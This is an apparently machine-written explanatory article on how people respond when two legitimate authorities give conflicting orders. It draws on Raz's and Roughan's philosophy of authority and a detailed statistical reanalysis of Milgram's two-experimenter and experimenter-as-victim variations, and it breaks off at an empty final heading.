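# How people respond when two legitimate authorities give conflicting instructions

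## What counts as a conflict between two legitimate authorities?

People sometimes receive incompatible instructions from two people who both have a right to instruct them. Researchers have studied these conflicts in laboratories, hospitals and cockpits, and more recently in AI systems that take instructions from several sources. The experimental evidence begins with studies that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram first described his method in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963).

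In a hypothetical case, a patient with a mechanical heart valve is on a blood-thinning drip and due for surgery in the morning. The cardiologist tells the nurse to keep the drip running because a clot on the valve could kill the patient. The surgeon tells her to stop it because the patient could bleed to death during surgery. This is a conflict between two legitimate authorities because both doctors are treating the patient, both may give orders about the drip, and the nurse cannot follow both orders.

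An authority is a person or body whom others accept as having a right to direct someone's actions in a given setting. That right is limited to the setting, so neither doctor could tell the nurse how to vote. An instruction tells someone to do something or not to do it. An authority is legitimate when the person receiving the instruction recognises a right to give instructions of that kind. Political philosophers usually mean more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), in its 2025 revision, separates de facto authority, which people generally obey because they believe it has the right to rule, from authority that really has that right. Writers outside political philosophy often call the de facto kind "legitimate", and so do most psychologists. Whether the nurse is correct to accept the two doctors' orders is therefore a separate question, discussed below.

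Compliance means doing what an instruction says, for whatever reason. Many philosophers reserve the word "obedience" for doing something because someone with authority said to do it. A nurse who leaves the drip running because she has read about valve clots and agrees with the cardiologist has complied with his order without obeying it in this narrow sense. Someone watching her could not tell whether she was obeying or only complying, and experimenters have the same problem with their subjects.

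### Conflicts of other kinds

Milgram's basic experiment had only one authority, whose orders conflicted with the volunteer's own reluctance to hurt someone, so the conflict was between authority and conscience. Milgram also described the volunteer as facing the competing demands of two persons, since the victim wanted the shocks to end. But he distinguished the experimenter's demand, which had the weight of science behind it, from the victim's, which came from pain. A person in pain has a strong moral claim on whoever is causing it, but that claim does not give them a recognised right to run the session.

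One variation came close to giving him such a right. In it, the victim agreed to take part only on condition that he could leave when he wanted. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), a reanalysis of the whole series, reports that 16 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest shock, against 25 of 40 in the comparable version without the condition. The difference was not statistically reliable once Haslam and colleagues allowed for the other ways in which Milgram's versions differed.

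Peers can also reduce obedience to an authority. In another variation, two more "teachers", both secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue while the experimenter urged the real volunteer to go on. Only 4 of 40 volunteers reached the highest shock. This was one of the largest falls in obedience in the series, even though the two peers had no right to direct anybody. A fall in obedience alone is therefore poor evidence that a conflict between authorities caused it.

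Disagreement between two experts who only give advice is a different case. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A patient who hears two diagnoses has to decide which doctor to believe, but she can follow either or neither and isn't accountable to anyone for her choice. The two kinds of authority can be hard to tell apart on a hospital ward, because the same cardiologist may give the surgeon an opinion and later write an order on the drug chart, though only the order puts the nurse in the position described above.

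### Standing, form and response

Both doctors in the example are senior, and the nurse can see nothing that places one above the other, so this is an equal-standing conflict. If the surgeon were a trainee in a second month on the ward, the standing would be unequal. Only differences the nurse can see count. The hospital may have a chart that ranks the two consultants, but it cannot help her if she has never seen it. A tie-break is any feature or rule that leads her to choose one doctor over the other. It need not be sensible, and she might go with whoever spoke last. Sociologists treat her situation as a case of role conflict, in which someone faces incompatible expectations from people entitled to hold them.

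Conflicts also differ in form. The disagreement over the drip is a stop–go conflict, in which one authority orders an action to continue and the other orders it to stop. The conflict is different if the cardiologist wants the patient in the scanner and the surgeon wants him in the anaesthetist's clinic, both at noon. The nurse might be able to take him to one and then the other, but if she does nothing, she disobeys both doctors.

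In a stop–go conflict, the nurse has no such neutral option. Even doing nothing about the drip carries out one of the two orders, and which one depends on the equipment. A drip runs until somebody closes it, so while she hesitates she is following the cardiologist's order. Milgram's shock machine needed a new switch press for each shock, so a volunteer delivered no shocks while hesitating. Hesitation would therefore favour "go" on the ward and "stop" in the laboratory, which is a reason for care in applying results from one setting to the other.

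The nurse can follow one doctor. She can compromise, perhaps by halving the drip rate, although neither doctor asked for that and it might expose the patient to both clotting and bleeding. She can stall, ask the doctors which of them is in charge, or appeal to someone above both. She can also withdraw and hand the patient to a colleague, who then faces the same conflict. In practice these responses overlap, since a nurse who has phoned a senior doctor is also stalling until the doctor calls back. A study that recorded only whether the drip was running at midnight would miss most of this.

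### Can both authorities be legitimate?

If legitimacy depends on recognition, two doctors can clearly both have legitimate authority over a nurse, at least until their orders contradict each other. She accepted both doctors' orders yesterday and has no obvious reason to reject either doctor's today. It is harder to say whether two contradictory orders can both bind her.

The best-known account of when a directive binds comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, described his subject as the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another. His answer, the "service conception", rests on three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

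- Directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the person directed (the dependence thesis).
- The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would probably comply better with those reasons by following the directives than by trying to follow the reasons directly (the normal justification thesis).
- A binding directive excludes and replaces the reasons it covers. The person does not add it to the scales with everything else (the preemption thesis).

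The nurse had a reason to keep the patient alive before anyone gave her an order. The cardiologist knows far more than she does about clots on heart valves, so she is more likely to keep the patient alive by following his order than by working out the dose herself. Once he has given the order, she should not reconsider whether the patient needs the drug.

Raz's test applies separately to each person and subject, and a directive may exclude some reasons but not others. A manager's order can displace an employee's view about which task is more efficient without displacing the objection that the task is dangerous. Many apparent conflicts are not real ones because one authority has no power over the matter in question. If a hospital rule gives the surgical team control of all drips on the eve of an operation, the cardiologist's order about a drip is outside his remit and only the surgical team's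 order binds.

Some overlaps remain, however, and the legal philosopher Nicole Roughan's book *Authorities* (2013) focuses on them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the simplest source of overlap is that different authorities may be expert in different values. The surgeon wants to prevent bleeding and the cardiologist wants to prevent clots, so they give the nurse opposite orders. Both pass Raz's test, because she would do better by deferring to either of them than by relying on her own judgment.

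Roughan argues that this leaves Raz with a dilemma. To choose non-arbitrarily, the nurse needs a reason to prefer one order. The obvious reason is the relative danger of bleeding and clotting, but each doctor's order was supposed to replace her own judgment about that. If she weighs the dangers herself, she has stopped treating the doctors as authorities. If she respects both orders, she has to find a reason that neither order excludes, and Roughan thinks it implausible that people could usually do so with reasonable time and effort. Raz allows people to override a directive in clear cases, which spares them from deliberating every time, but this does little for a nurse with two competent orders, neither of which is an obvious blunder.

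Other critics think that Raz's test counts too many people and institutions as authorities. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The adviser passes the test but has no standing to demand that the client comply. A defender of Raz can reply that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, which do not bind a client who would rather not pursue the money. Thomas Christiano's example is harder to answer. George, an opponent of the Nazis, accepts a post running their chemical weapons factory because he will do it worse than anyone else they could appoint. He slows production best by following their orders, which seems to make the Nazis an authority over him by Raz's test. If these critics are right, some supposed conflicts between authorities involve only one authority, or none. The case of the two doctors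 still counts as a conflict, because the nurse answers to both of them within an institution that has a decent purpose.

Roughan's solution is to treat authority as relative. Where several authorities overlap, each is legitimate only if it has an appropriate relationship with the others, so an authority can't be judged solely by its relation to the person it directs. Depending on the matter, the relationship between authorities might be a formal hierarchy or an informal habit of consultation. Cochran (2017), in *Book Review of Authorities*, quotes her as making legal authorities responsible for keeping the people under their shared authority out of practical conflict and confusion about their obligations. On this view, two consultants who write contradictory orders without speaking to each other have each weakened their own claim to the nurse's obedience.

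Roughan would let some conflicts remain. Her most detailed example concerns river use in New Zealand, where she would recognise both the Crown and Māori authorities because each protects values that the other might neglect. Cochran quotes her as saying that conflict between them can preserve competing values.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this helps someone who receives conflicting directives. To know whom to obey, that person must now also judge the relations between the authorities, without using the reasons that their directives exclude. Different values may also call for different relationships between the authorities within a single dispute. And where authorities back their orders with force, somebody eventually has to decide which order stands, because a company can't be both allowed and forbidden to exploit the river.

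The objection about the burden of judgement seems right for a nurse with a few minutes to act. Roughan's condition works better as a demand on the two doctors, who could have telephoned each other, than as a method for choosing between them. But it also suggests that people may stop recognising authorities who openly contradict each other, whether or not a philosopher would say that the authorities had lost their right. An experiment could test this.

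### Milgram's standard procedure

Three people take part in each session. The experimenter, originally played by a 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, runs it. The volunteer takes the role of teacher and is the only one whose behaviour is under study. The learner is an accomplice, originally played by a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant. For the version he published in 1963, Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven and paid each of them $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened. The men believed the study was about memory. The volunteer and the accomplice drew slips from a hat to decide who would teach, but both slips said "Teacher", so the volunteer always got that role.

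The experimenter straps the learner into a chair in the next room and attaches an electrode to his wrist. The teacher reads out pairs of words and then tests the learner on them. For every wrong answer, the teacher must give a shock one step stronger than the last. The machine has 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels that run from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and end in "XXX". The learner receives no shocks, but the teacher receives one real shock of 45 volts beforehand, which helps convince him that the machine is real.

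When the teacher balks, the experimenter responds with up to four scripted prods in a fixed order. He begins with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that fails, he says that the experiment requires it, then that it is "absolutely essential that you continue", and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refuses after the fourth prod, the session ends. If the teacher continues but balks again later, the experimenter starts again from the first prod. The obedience rate is the share of teachers who reach 450 volts.

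The experimenter in Milgram's study could not punish anyone. Milgram attributed the experimenter's hold over the volunteers partly to Yale's reputation, the apparent worth of the research and the volunteers' own promise to help. He also noted that nobody quite knows what a psychologist may demand of a subject, and that the closed setting gave the volunteers no chance to talk it over with others. The volunteers could therefore hardly appeal to someone higher.

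The learner behaves differently in different versions of the experiment, and accounts often confuse them. In the 1963 paper, he doesn't protest until 300 volts, when he pounds on the wall. In the later "voice-feedback" version, which became the usual baseline, he complains aloud as the shocks grow. At 150 volts, according to the script quoted in Scientific American, he shouts, "Experimenter, get me out of here!" He is addressing the experimenter, not the teacher giving the shocks. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, pooled eight of the studies and found that teachers were most likely to quit at 150 volts. They did not become more likely to quit as the learner expressed more pain.

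In the voice-feedback baseline, 25 of 40 teachers (62.5%) went to the end. In a second baseline, where the learner also mentioned heart trouble at the start and protested about it later, 26 of 40 (65%) did. The 1963 version also produced 26 of 40, which explains some of the confusion. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of that version had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would go to the end.

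These rates are approximate, even though they are given with decimals. When Milgram repeated the heart-trouble version with different actors as experimenter and learner, 20 of 40 teachers obeyed, a drop of 15 percentage points with no change in the design. The version in which two experimenters contradicted each other, where Haslam and colleagues found lower obedience, had only 20 participants.

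## What happened when Milgram's two experimenters gave opposite orders?

The version with two contradictory experimenters is Experiment 15 in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram's full account of the series. Before giving the result, he listed some possible effects of dividing authority. The volunteer's own values might decide which experimenter he followed. The two orders might produce a compromise. Or the volunteer might be under more strain than ever, because he now had to decide whom to obey as well as whether to keep shocking a man.

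### The disagreement at 150 volts

Two experimenters meet the volunteer instead of one. Both wear the grey technician's coat, are about the same age and height, and take turns reading the instructions. They strap the usual learner, the accountant, into the chair and then sit behind the same control table, where both appear to record his answers. Milgram wanted nothing visible to place one man above the other, so this was an equal-standing conflict. The one difference he mentions is that one experimenter seemed slightly softer in manner, and in the transcript he printed, that man wants to stop.

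The two experimenters agreed until 150 volts, when the learner made his first vehement protest. One then gave the usual order to go on, and the other told the volunteer to stop. According to Milgram, they directed their remarks at the volunteer and did not argue with each other. They came across as two equally confident bosses who disagreed. In the transcript, one said that they would have to stop, then that the man was in pain, and then ordered a halt. The other answered that the experiment required them to go on and that they had no choice. The volunteer said, "I wish you two would make up your minds," and asked which it was going to be. Milgram thought the scene was less strained than one might have expected.

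Of the 20 volunteers, one had stopped before the disagreement. Eighteen stopped when it began, and the last man stopped one step later.

Milgram concluded that the disagreement had "completely paralyzed action". On the question of cruelty, he observed that anyone who privately wanted to hurt the learner now had a scientist's permission to do it, and nobody used it. He added that nothing the learner did in any other version stopped people so abruptly.

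Some volunteers tried repeatedly, at times frantically, to find out which experimenter was senior. Milgram does not report how many did this or what the experimenters answered. Those details would be useful, because asking was the closest a volunteer in a closed laboratory could come to appealing to a higher authority, and because a person who urgently wants to know who is in charge has probably not yet decided what to do.

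### The second part that Milgram left out

The usual summary of Experiment 15 is that nobody obeyed. Scientific American lists it as one of three versions in which no one reached 450 volts, and a table in *The Obedience Experiments*, a later survey of the series, gives the number who obeyed as 0 of 20.

Haslam and colleagues give a different figure, based on Milgram's notes and handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. They treat the experiment as having had two parts. Part A ended at 150 volts. In part B, 4 of the 20 volunteers reached 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues used part B in their reanalysis because part A had not given every volunteer a chance to defy the experimenter.

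If part A finished at 150 volts whatever the volunteer did, nobody could have reached 450, and the published zero should not be compared directly with the 65% from the baseline. But Milgram reports that one man went a step beyond the disagreement, which would have been impossible if every session had finished at 150. A few pages later he writes, somewhat inconsistently, that the incompatible orders led to no shocks at all.

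Haslam and colleagues do not describe part B, Milgram's book does not mention it, and there seems to be no published description elsewhere. In another of Milgram's two-part experiments, an ordinary man who appeared to be a fellow volunteer suggested the shock levels. The second part began only after the real volunteer had refused. The man then took over the machine, and Milgram observed whether the volunteer would intervene. If Experiment 15 followed the same pattern, part B began once the volunteers had stopped at 150 volts.

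What happened next is not known. The experimenter who wanted to stop may have given way or left the room so that his colleague could resume. In that case, 16 of 20 volunteers did not go to the end even though neither experimenter was objecting any longer, so the disagreement still affected them after it was over. Or both men may have stayed and kept contradicting each other. Four volunteers would then have followed the order to continue to the end while the other experimenter was still objecting, and Milgram's claim that nobody took advantage of that order would be wrong. Interpreting the figure of 4 in 20 properly requires knowing which of these happened, if either did.

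### How much the numbers can bear

Even if the zero is a fair count, 20 people is a small sample. Suppose that some fraction *p* of all possible volunteers would have gone to the end. The chance that none of 20 does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 20 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nobody:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

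A true obedience rate of up to about 14% is therefore consistent with Milgram's result. For part B, the 95% confidence interval around 4 in 20 runs from about 6% to 44%, which includes the 40% rate in the version where the learner had reserved the right to leave.

Haslam and colleagues appear to offer much firmer evidence. They pooled data from 740 volunteers across 21 versions of the experiment, coded each version on 14 properties, and used logistic regression to estimate each property's effect on obedience with the others held constant. One property, "inconsistency" between experimenters, had a statistically significant coefficient of −2.01 (standard error 0.73, p = 0.006).

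Only Experiment 15 was coded as inconsistent. A separate code marked the use of two experimenters, which Experiment 15 shared with only one other version. In that version, an experimenter took the learner's place and 13 of 20 volunteers went to the end. The two versions have identical codes on every other property, so that number comes entirely from comparing them, and the other 700 people don't affect it.

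The coefficient can be calculated by hand. Logistic regression models log-odds, which here means the natural logarithm of the ratio of participants who obeyed to those who did not.

- Experiment 15: ln(4/16) = −1.39
- The other version with two experimenters: ln(13/7) = 0.62
- Difference: −1.39 − 0.62 = −2.01
- Standard error: √(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/13 + 1/7) = 0.73

Both figures match the published ones. The odds of going to the end in Experiment 15 were about a seventh of the odds in the other version, with a 95% interval from about a thirtieth to a little over a half. The effect is large, but the estimate is based on 40 people, only four of whom are the obedient volunteers of part B.

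The comparison is also odd because the two experimenters disagreed in both versions. When one of them sat in the chair, he too demanded an end to the shocks while his colleague insisted on continuing. Haslam and colleagues coded that version as consistent, presumably because only one of the two was still acting as experimenter. Their coefficient therefore measures the difference between two kinds of disagreement, not between disagreement and agreement.

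The voice-feedback baseline, which had a single experimenter and in which 25 of 40 volunteers obeyed, is a more natural comparison. With that baseline, the same calculation gives −1.90 with a standard error of 0.65. The conclusion that fewer people went to the end in part B therefore holds with either comparison group, though it's still unclear what part B was.

### Paralysis or taking a side

The main weakness of Experiment 15 is that a volunteer who could not decide and one who had firmly decided to stop would have produced the same result. Milgram wrote of paralysis because he thought the two orders cancelled each other and left the volunteer with no instruction to carry out. But a volunteer who stopped pressing switches had also done exactly what one of the experimenters told him to do. Testing 2,000 volunteers instead of 20 would not have shown which explanation was right.

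Experiment 12 in the same series makes it plausible that participants in Experiment 15 were just obeying the order to stop. In Experiment 12, a single experimenter called a halt after 150 volts, citing the learner's reactions and heart condition. The learner objected that a friend of his had gone to the end and that giving up would be an affront to his manliness. All 20 volunteers stopped when the experimenter told them to, so an order to stop was enough to end the shocks without any conflict between authorities. The same explanation fits Experiment 15 if we assume only that the second experimenter's order to continue didn't undo the effect of the order to stop.

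In Milgram's Experiment 12, only the learner wanted the shocks to continue, whereas in Experiment 15 one of the two experimenters did. If the volunteers in Experiment 15 were responding only to authority, and the two experimenters had equal authority, some volunteers should have followed one man and some the other, unless the two orders cancelled out. Instead, 18 of the 19 volunteers who heard the disagreement stopped at once. So either the orders did cancel out, or something other than authority favoured stopping.

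One obvious possibility is that the volunteers already wanted to stop. Many in the baseline said they did, even as they went on pressing the switches. The experimenter who called a halt gave a man in that position a way out that required no disobedience. Milgram's own list of possibilities began with this one, that a person's values might decide which authority he followed. He did not return to it when he interpreted the result, although the result fits it at least as well as it fits paralysis. The machine also favoured stopping, because it gave no shock unless the volunteer pressed a switch.

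The best evidence for paralysis is that volunteers asked which order stood or tried to find out who was the boss, as people do when they are stuck. But a volunteer who had already decided to stop might have asked the same question out of politeness, to let the two scientists settle it. Getting up to release the learner would clearly have meant taking a side. Volunteers often did this when the man in the chair was an experimenter and an ordinary man was urging them on. Milgram doesn't mention anyone doing it in Experiment 15, which counts slightly in favour of paralysis.

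Milgram did not try either of two designs that could have shown whether volunteers who stopped were paralysed or had sided with the experimenter who told them to stop. In the first, the voltage would rise by itself unless the volunteer held down a switch, so a paralysed volunteer would let the shocks continue and one who sided with that experimenter would hold the switch down. In the second, both orders would require an action, so doing nothing would disobey both.

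The timing also makes the result hard to interpret, because the experimenters began to disagree just as the learner first demanded to leave, when volunteers in other versions were most likely to quit. The protest cannot explain the result by itself, since most volunteers in the baseline heard it and still went to the end. But it may have made the order to stop far more persuasive. The experimenter who wanted to stop said that the learner was in pain, and the volunteer had just heard the learner cry out. If this experimenter had called a halt at 60 volts, before any complaint, he might have seemed fussy, and the volunteers might have waited for the two scientists to settle it or gone along with the more confident one. So Experiment 15 doesn't show whether a disagreement between authorities stops people who have no independent reason to want to stop.

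### Did the volunteers believe in the shocks?

Some critics doubt that Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting anyone. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, traces the most lasting form of this objection to Orne and Holland, who argued in 1968 that volunteers would have sensed that a university would not let a man be seriously harmed in its laboratory. If so, continuing to the highest shock would reflect a reasonable inference about Yale and would not show much about obedience.

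The archive gives this some support. In an analysis Milgram never published, his assistant Taketo Murata compared the volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain with those who did not. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan, Wanner and colleagues, 2019) reports that the full believers gave lower shocks on average in 18 of the 23 versions. If belief made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in a hundred times. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) quotes Perry as concluding that the volunteers made commonsense judgements about whether the set-up was real and acted on them.

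Hollander and Turowetz listened to interviews that Milgram's team recorded with 91 volunteers immediately after their sessions. Of the 46 who had gone to the end, 72% explained at some point that the learner had not really been harmed, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, so many evidently gave both reasons.

Milgram replied that 80.1% of his volunteers later said they had fully or probably believed the shocks were real. The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look, because a person could believe both that the shocks were real and that they did no lasting damage, as the experimenter kept saying. People who had gone to the end also had a motive to remember having doubts. Milgram describes a woman who trembled as she continued to 450 volts and was astonished to learn that the learner was an actor.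 Some months later, she wrote on a questionnaire that her "mature and well-educated brain" had never believed the shocks were real.

Russell and Gregory think the argument over whether volunteers believed in the shocks misses the point. The learner was behind a wall, so no volunteer could be certain that the shocks were fake, and anyone who went on because he suspected a trick was risking another man's safety. They quote a volunteer from an unpublished version in which the learner was a friend or relative. He told the experimenter that he didn't believe in the shocks, and when the experimenter asked why he didn't just continue, he answered that he couldn't take the chance. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to discard the experiments altogether, but it also implies that a high obedience rate partly measures how willing people are to trust a hunch.

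Disbelief does not explain Experiment 15 in the same way, because it gives people a reason to continue and almost everyone here stopped. Murata's comparison also can't show much about the moment of disagreement. Of the 20 volunteers, 18 stopped at the same switch, so there was hardly any difference in shock level that belief could explain.

The critics' argument does suggest another reason why the volunteers stopped. If people went on in the baseline because they trusted Yale's scientists to keep the learner safe, they lost that assurance when one of the scientists said that the man was in pain and the experiment could not go on. On this reading, his statement gave them evidence as well as an order, and they might have stopped just as quickly for a visiting doctor with no right to direct them. Experiment 15 cannot separate the effect of what the scientist said from the effect of his authority.

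It would also be useful to know whether the quarrel looked staged to the volunteers, but Milgram's team had a strong reason not to raise the subject of acting with them. Russell, drawing on Perry's archival work, reports that volunteers in the first 18 versions, including this one, generally went home without hearing that the shocks were fake.

### Did the experimenters keep to a script?

Gibson (2013), in *'The last possible resort'*, checked Milgram's account of the prods against recordings of the voice-feedback baseline and found a tactic that Milgram never mentioned in print. In three sessions, when a volunteer resisted, the experimenter left the room, apparently to check on the learner, then came back and told the volunteer to continue. He told the first of these volunteers that the learner seemed willing enough to go on.

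In a recording from August 1961, Milgram and John Williams, who played the experimenter, discuss this tactic after an evening's sessions. They agreed that Williams should use it only as a last resort and only if the volunteer specifically asked about the learner. Williams then used it twice more and broke the agreement both times. He left the room once without having tried the fourth prod, and once without having tried the third or fourth.

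The experimenter seems to have strayed further from the script over the months. Russell cites Perry's finding that the experimenter scrupulously stopped after the fourth prod in the early versions, but in the twentieth, which used women volunteers, he told one of them to continue 26 times. Experiment 15 was the fifteenth that Milgram ran, so it came between these two points. In later work that Russell quotes, Gibson is fairly forgiving of these departures, because he regards perfect standardisation as something scientists aspire to but do not achieve.

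Departures of this kind pushed volunteers towards continuing. If the experimenter who wanted to go on improvised extra pressure in Experiment 15, it evidently failed, which if anything strengthens the finding that people stopped. The finding would be weaker if he pressed less hard than usual. Milgram insists that the experimenter pressed no less hard than in the other versions, but the printed transcript gives some reason to doubt this. In the standard fourth prod, the experimenter says that the *volunteer* has no other choice. In the transcript, he tells the "gentlemen" in the room that "*we* have no other choice", which is closer to an appeal to everyone present than to an order.

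In his last line the same experimenter addresses a "Mr. Williams". This may have been the volunteer's name, real or invented by Milgram, but it was also the name of the man who usually played the experimenter. If the remark was meant for that Williams, then he was giving the order to stop, with months of practice in the part by then, and a less experienced man was giving the order to continue. The two would not have been so evenly matched. Gibson's method of going back to the tapes could settle this if recordings of Experiment 15 survive, and might also show what happened in part B.

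## Why did an experimenter lose his authority when he became the victim?

For Experiment 16, Milgram kept the matched pair of experimenters from Experiment 15 but put one of them in the learner's chair. He wanted to find out whether a man's authority comes with his title or lasts only while he holds a certain position in the experiment. He pointed out that a king may have enormous authority on the throne but be unable to command anyone from prison.

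### The coin toss

The volunteer is waiting in the laboratory with both experimenters when they learn by telephone that the fourth participant has cancelled. The experimenters need to finish collecting data that night, so one suggests that an experimenter stand in, as a poor substitute who would still fill the quota. They flip a coin, and the loser draws with the volunteer for the parts of teacher and learner, as an ordinary participant would. The draw is rigged to put the experimenter in the learner's chair. At 150 volts he shouts that he has had enough and demands to be released. His colleague insists that the experiment continue.

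Thirteen of the 20 volunteers (65%) went on to 450 volts, a rate close to the voice-feedback baseline of 62.5%. Milgram concluded that the experimenter had fared no better than any other victim.

Six of the seven volunteers who refused to go on did so when the man in the chair demanded his release, and those who never refused ignored him completely. Some people in other versions of the experiment continued longer before refusing, such as Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician in the version with women volunteers, who stopped at 210 volts.

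### Who gave the order and who sat in the chair

The result makes more sense beside the versions in which an ordinary person took one side of the argument.

| Number in the book | Number in the archive | Who wanted the shocks to continue | Who wanted them to stop | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (baseline) | 2 | Experimenter | Ordinary learner | 25 of 40 |
| 12 | 10 | Ordinary learner | Experimenter | 0 of 20 |
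| 13 | 22 | Ordinary man | Ordinary learner | 4 of 20 |
| 14 | 12 | Ordinary man | Experimenter in the chair | 0 of 20 |
| 16 | 16 | Experimenter | Experimenter in the chair | 13 of 20 |

"Condition 12" can mean either of two experiments, because Milgram's book numbers the versions by theme, while the archive appears to number them in the order he ran them. Haslam and colleagues, who use the archive's numbers, also record the two zero results as 20 out of 20, because obeying the experimenter in those versions meant stopping. Scientific American says that nobody reached 450 volts when the authority was the victim, which is true of Experiment 14 but not of Experiment 16.

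In Experiment 12, nobody gave the learner the further shocks he asked for, even though the experimenter who forbade them admitted that continuing the study would be valuable. Milgram took this to mean that volunteers thought the learner had less right over himself than the experimenter had over him. But Milgram conceded that he had changed too much at once to identify the cause.

In Experiment 14, an accomplice, called Mr. March in the printed transcript, drew the part of learner and said he would take the shocks only if he saw someone else go through it first. The experimenter, who had been complaining that he couldn't find enough people, offered to go first if March would take his turn straight afterwards. March sat at the experimenter's desk. At 150 volts the experimenter called out that it was enough, but March insisted on the full procedure. All 20 volunteers stopped at that first protest,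 and many ran to unstrap the experimenter. One told March that he could quit whenever he liked too.

Milgram thought the volunteers stopped because the higher-ranking man, who was in the chair, told them to. Most of the volunteers said they had stopped out of kindness and would have done the same for anybody. He thought they were underestimating the effect of authority.

Experiment 13 suggests that they were largely right. The experimenter left the room without saying which shock levels to use, and an ordinary man proposed raising the shock one step for every mistake. Sixteen of the 20 volunteers refused to continue with this system, although the victim was also an ordinary man and no scientist was there to call a halt. Four volunteers therefore went on in Experiment 13, compared with none in Experiment 14. The experimenter's rank can account for little more than that difference, which would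 turn up by chance about one time in ten. In Milgram's favour, all 20 volunteers in Experiment 14 stopped at the same switch. He also admitted that the staging of Experiment 13 was strained, which makes it an imperfect comparison.

Who gave the order to continue seems to have mattered far more than who the victim was. When an experimenter gave the order, nearly two-thirds of volunteers went to the end, whether the victim was an ordinary man or a scientist. When an ordinary man gave it, few or none did. It is therefore hard to show that an experimenter's rank protected him as the victim in either version.

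### Milgram's rule of rank

Milgram concluded from Experiments 14, 15 and 16 that people generally look for a clear hierarchy and follow whoever stands highest in it, rather than compromising between the two authorities. Even a tiny lead is enough ("a smidgen will do"), and he compared it to a pebble that sends one side of a balanced seesaw all the way down. If neither authority has a lead, nobody can act.

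Seven of the 20 volunteers in Experiment 16 refused to go on, although the rule, taken literally, predicts that all of them would have continued because the man at the desk had more authority.

The rule still holds if rank determines only who is in charge, not whether people obey him. On this reading, the coin toss turned a session with two authorities into an ordinary session with one. The experimenter at the desk became the sole authority, the one in the chair became an ordinary learner, and the usual share of volunteers refused. At the baseline rate, 12.5 out of 20 would have gone to the end, and 13 did. Milgram probably meant the rule this way, since he knew that more than a third of his volunteers disobeyed a lone experimenter.

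With only 20 people, though, the match is less impressive than it looks. The 95% confidence interval around 13 in 20 runs from about 41% to 85%. Suppose that a fraction *q* of volunteers still accepted the authority of the man in the chair and stopped when he told them to, while the rest obeyed at the baseline rate. The share reaching 450 volts would be:

(1 − *q*) × 0.625

Setting this to 0.41, the bottom of the interval, gives *q* ≈ 0.34. Up to about a third of volunteers could have sided with the experimenter in the chair without making the result surprising, so he may have kept a fair amount of authority or none.

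The claim that a slight lead in authority is enough has the least support. Only a coin toss decided the roles, but it left one experimenter at the control desk and the other strapped to an electrode, which is a large difference in position. A proper test would keep both experimenters at the desk and make one slightly senior. Experiment 15 came a little closer to this by accident, because one experimenter had a slightly softer manner. If any lead were enough, the volunteers might have followed the firmer man, who wanted to continue. They didn't, though his firmer manner did not give him higher rank.

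The argument is also somewhat circular. Milgram inferred that the man at the desk outranked the man in the chair partly from the volunteers' obedience to the man at the desk. Milgram does not report asking the volunteers who they thought was in charge.

### Role, consent and self-interest

An experimenter who drew lots with a member of the public arguably became a subject instead of an experimenter for the evening, and subjects in this laboratory had no recognised right to end a session. On this account, the volunteer never compared the two men's ranks, because only one of them was still acting as an experimenter. Milgram gives a similar explanation, starting with the point that the man had temporarily lowered his standing by willingly taking the victim's role.

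The way the man in the chair phrased his demand may have mattered, but Milgram prints no transcript of Experiment 16 and says only that the man performed like the regular victim. In Experiment 14, the experimenter eventually told March, "Regardless of what I said, I'm calling it off." He spoke like someone running a session, although the volunteer had already gone to free him. If the man in Experiment 16 only shouted that he had had enough, the volunteers heard an order from one experimenter and a plea from the other. They might have responded differently if he had declared from the chair that the generator was faulty and the session was over.

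Perhaps the volunteers thought that he had agreed to the shocks and should put up with them. In their summary of the archive, Haslam and colleagues describe the experimenter as volunteering to be the learner and leave out the coin, which makes his consent sound firmer than it does in the book. But consent made little difference in Experiment 14, where the experimenter had promised to go through "the whole business" and March reminded everyone of the promise, yet no volunteer held him to it.

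The experimenter in the chair also had a personal interest in stopping. Volunteers could dismiss his demand as what anyone would say while receiving shocks, whereas the experimenter who called a halt in Experiment 15 was in no pain and so seemed impartial. Yet the man in the chair was also an unusually good witness, since he knew the apparatus and could apparently feel what it did. If volunteers in Experiment 15 stopped because they took a scientist's words as evidence of harm, the volunteers here had stronger evidence, and 13 of them carried on. Some may have reasoned that a scientist would never sit down in a machine he thought dangerous. Haslam and colleagues report that, according to Milgram's notes, volunteers found some versions of the experiment difficult to take seriously, but they do not say which.

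The experimenter in Experiment 14 had changed role, given his consent and acquired an interest in stopping, and everyone still stopped, so none of these things makes a scientist's protest worthless in every setting. They could still weaken it when another scientist contradicts him, and Experiment 14 can't rule that out because March had so little influence to begin with. A new experiment could separate the explanations by putting the dissenting experimenter in the next room as an observer without electrodes. He would still be away from the desk, but he would have no pain to escape and no agreement to keep.

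### Face to face

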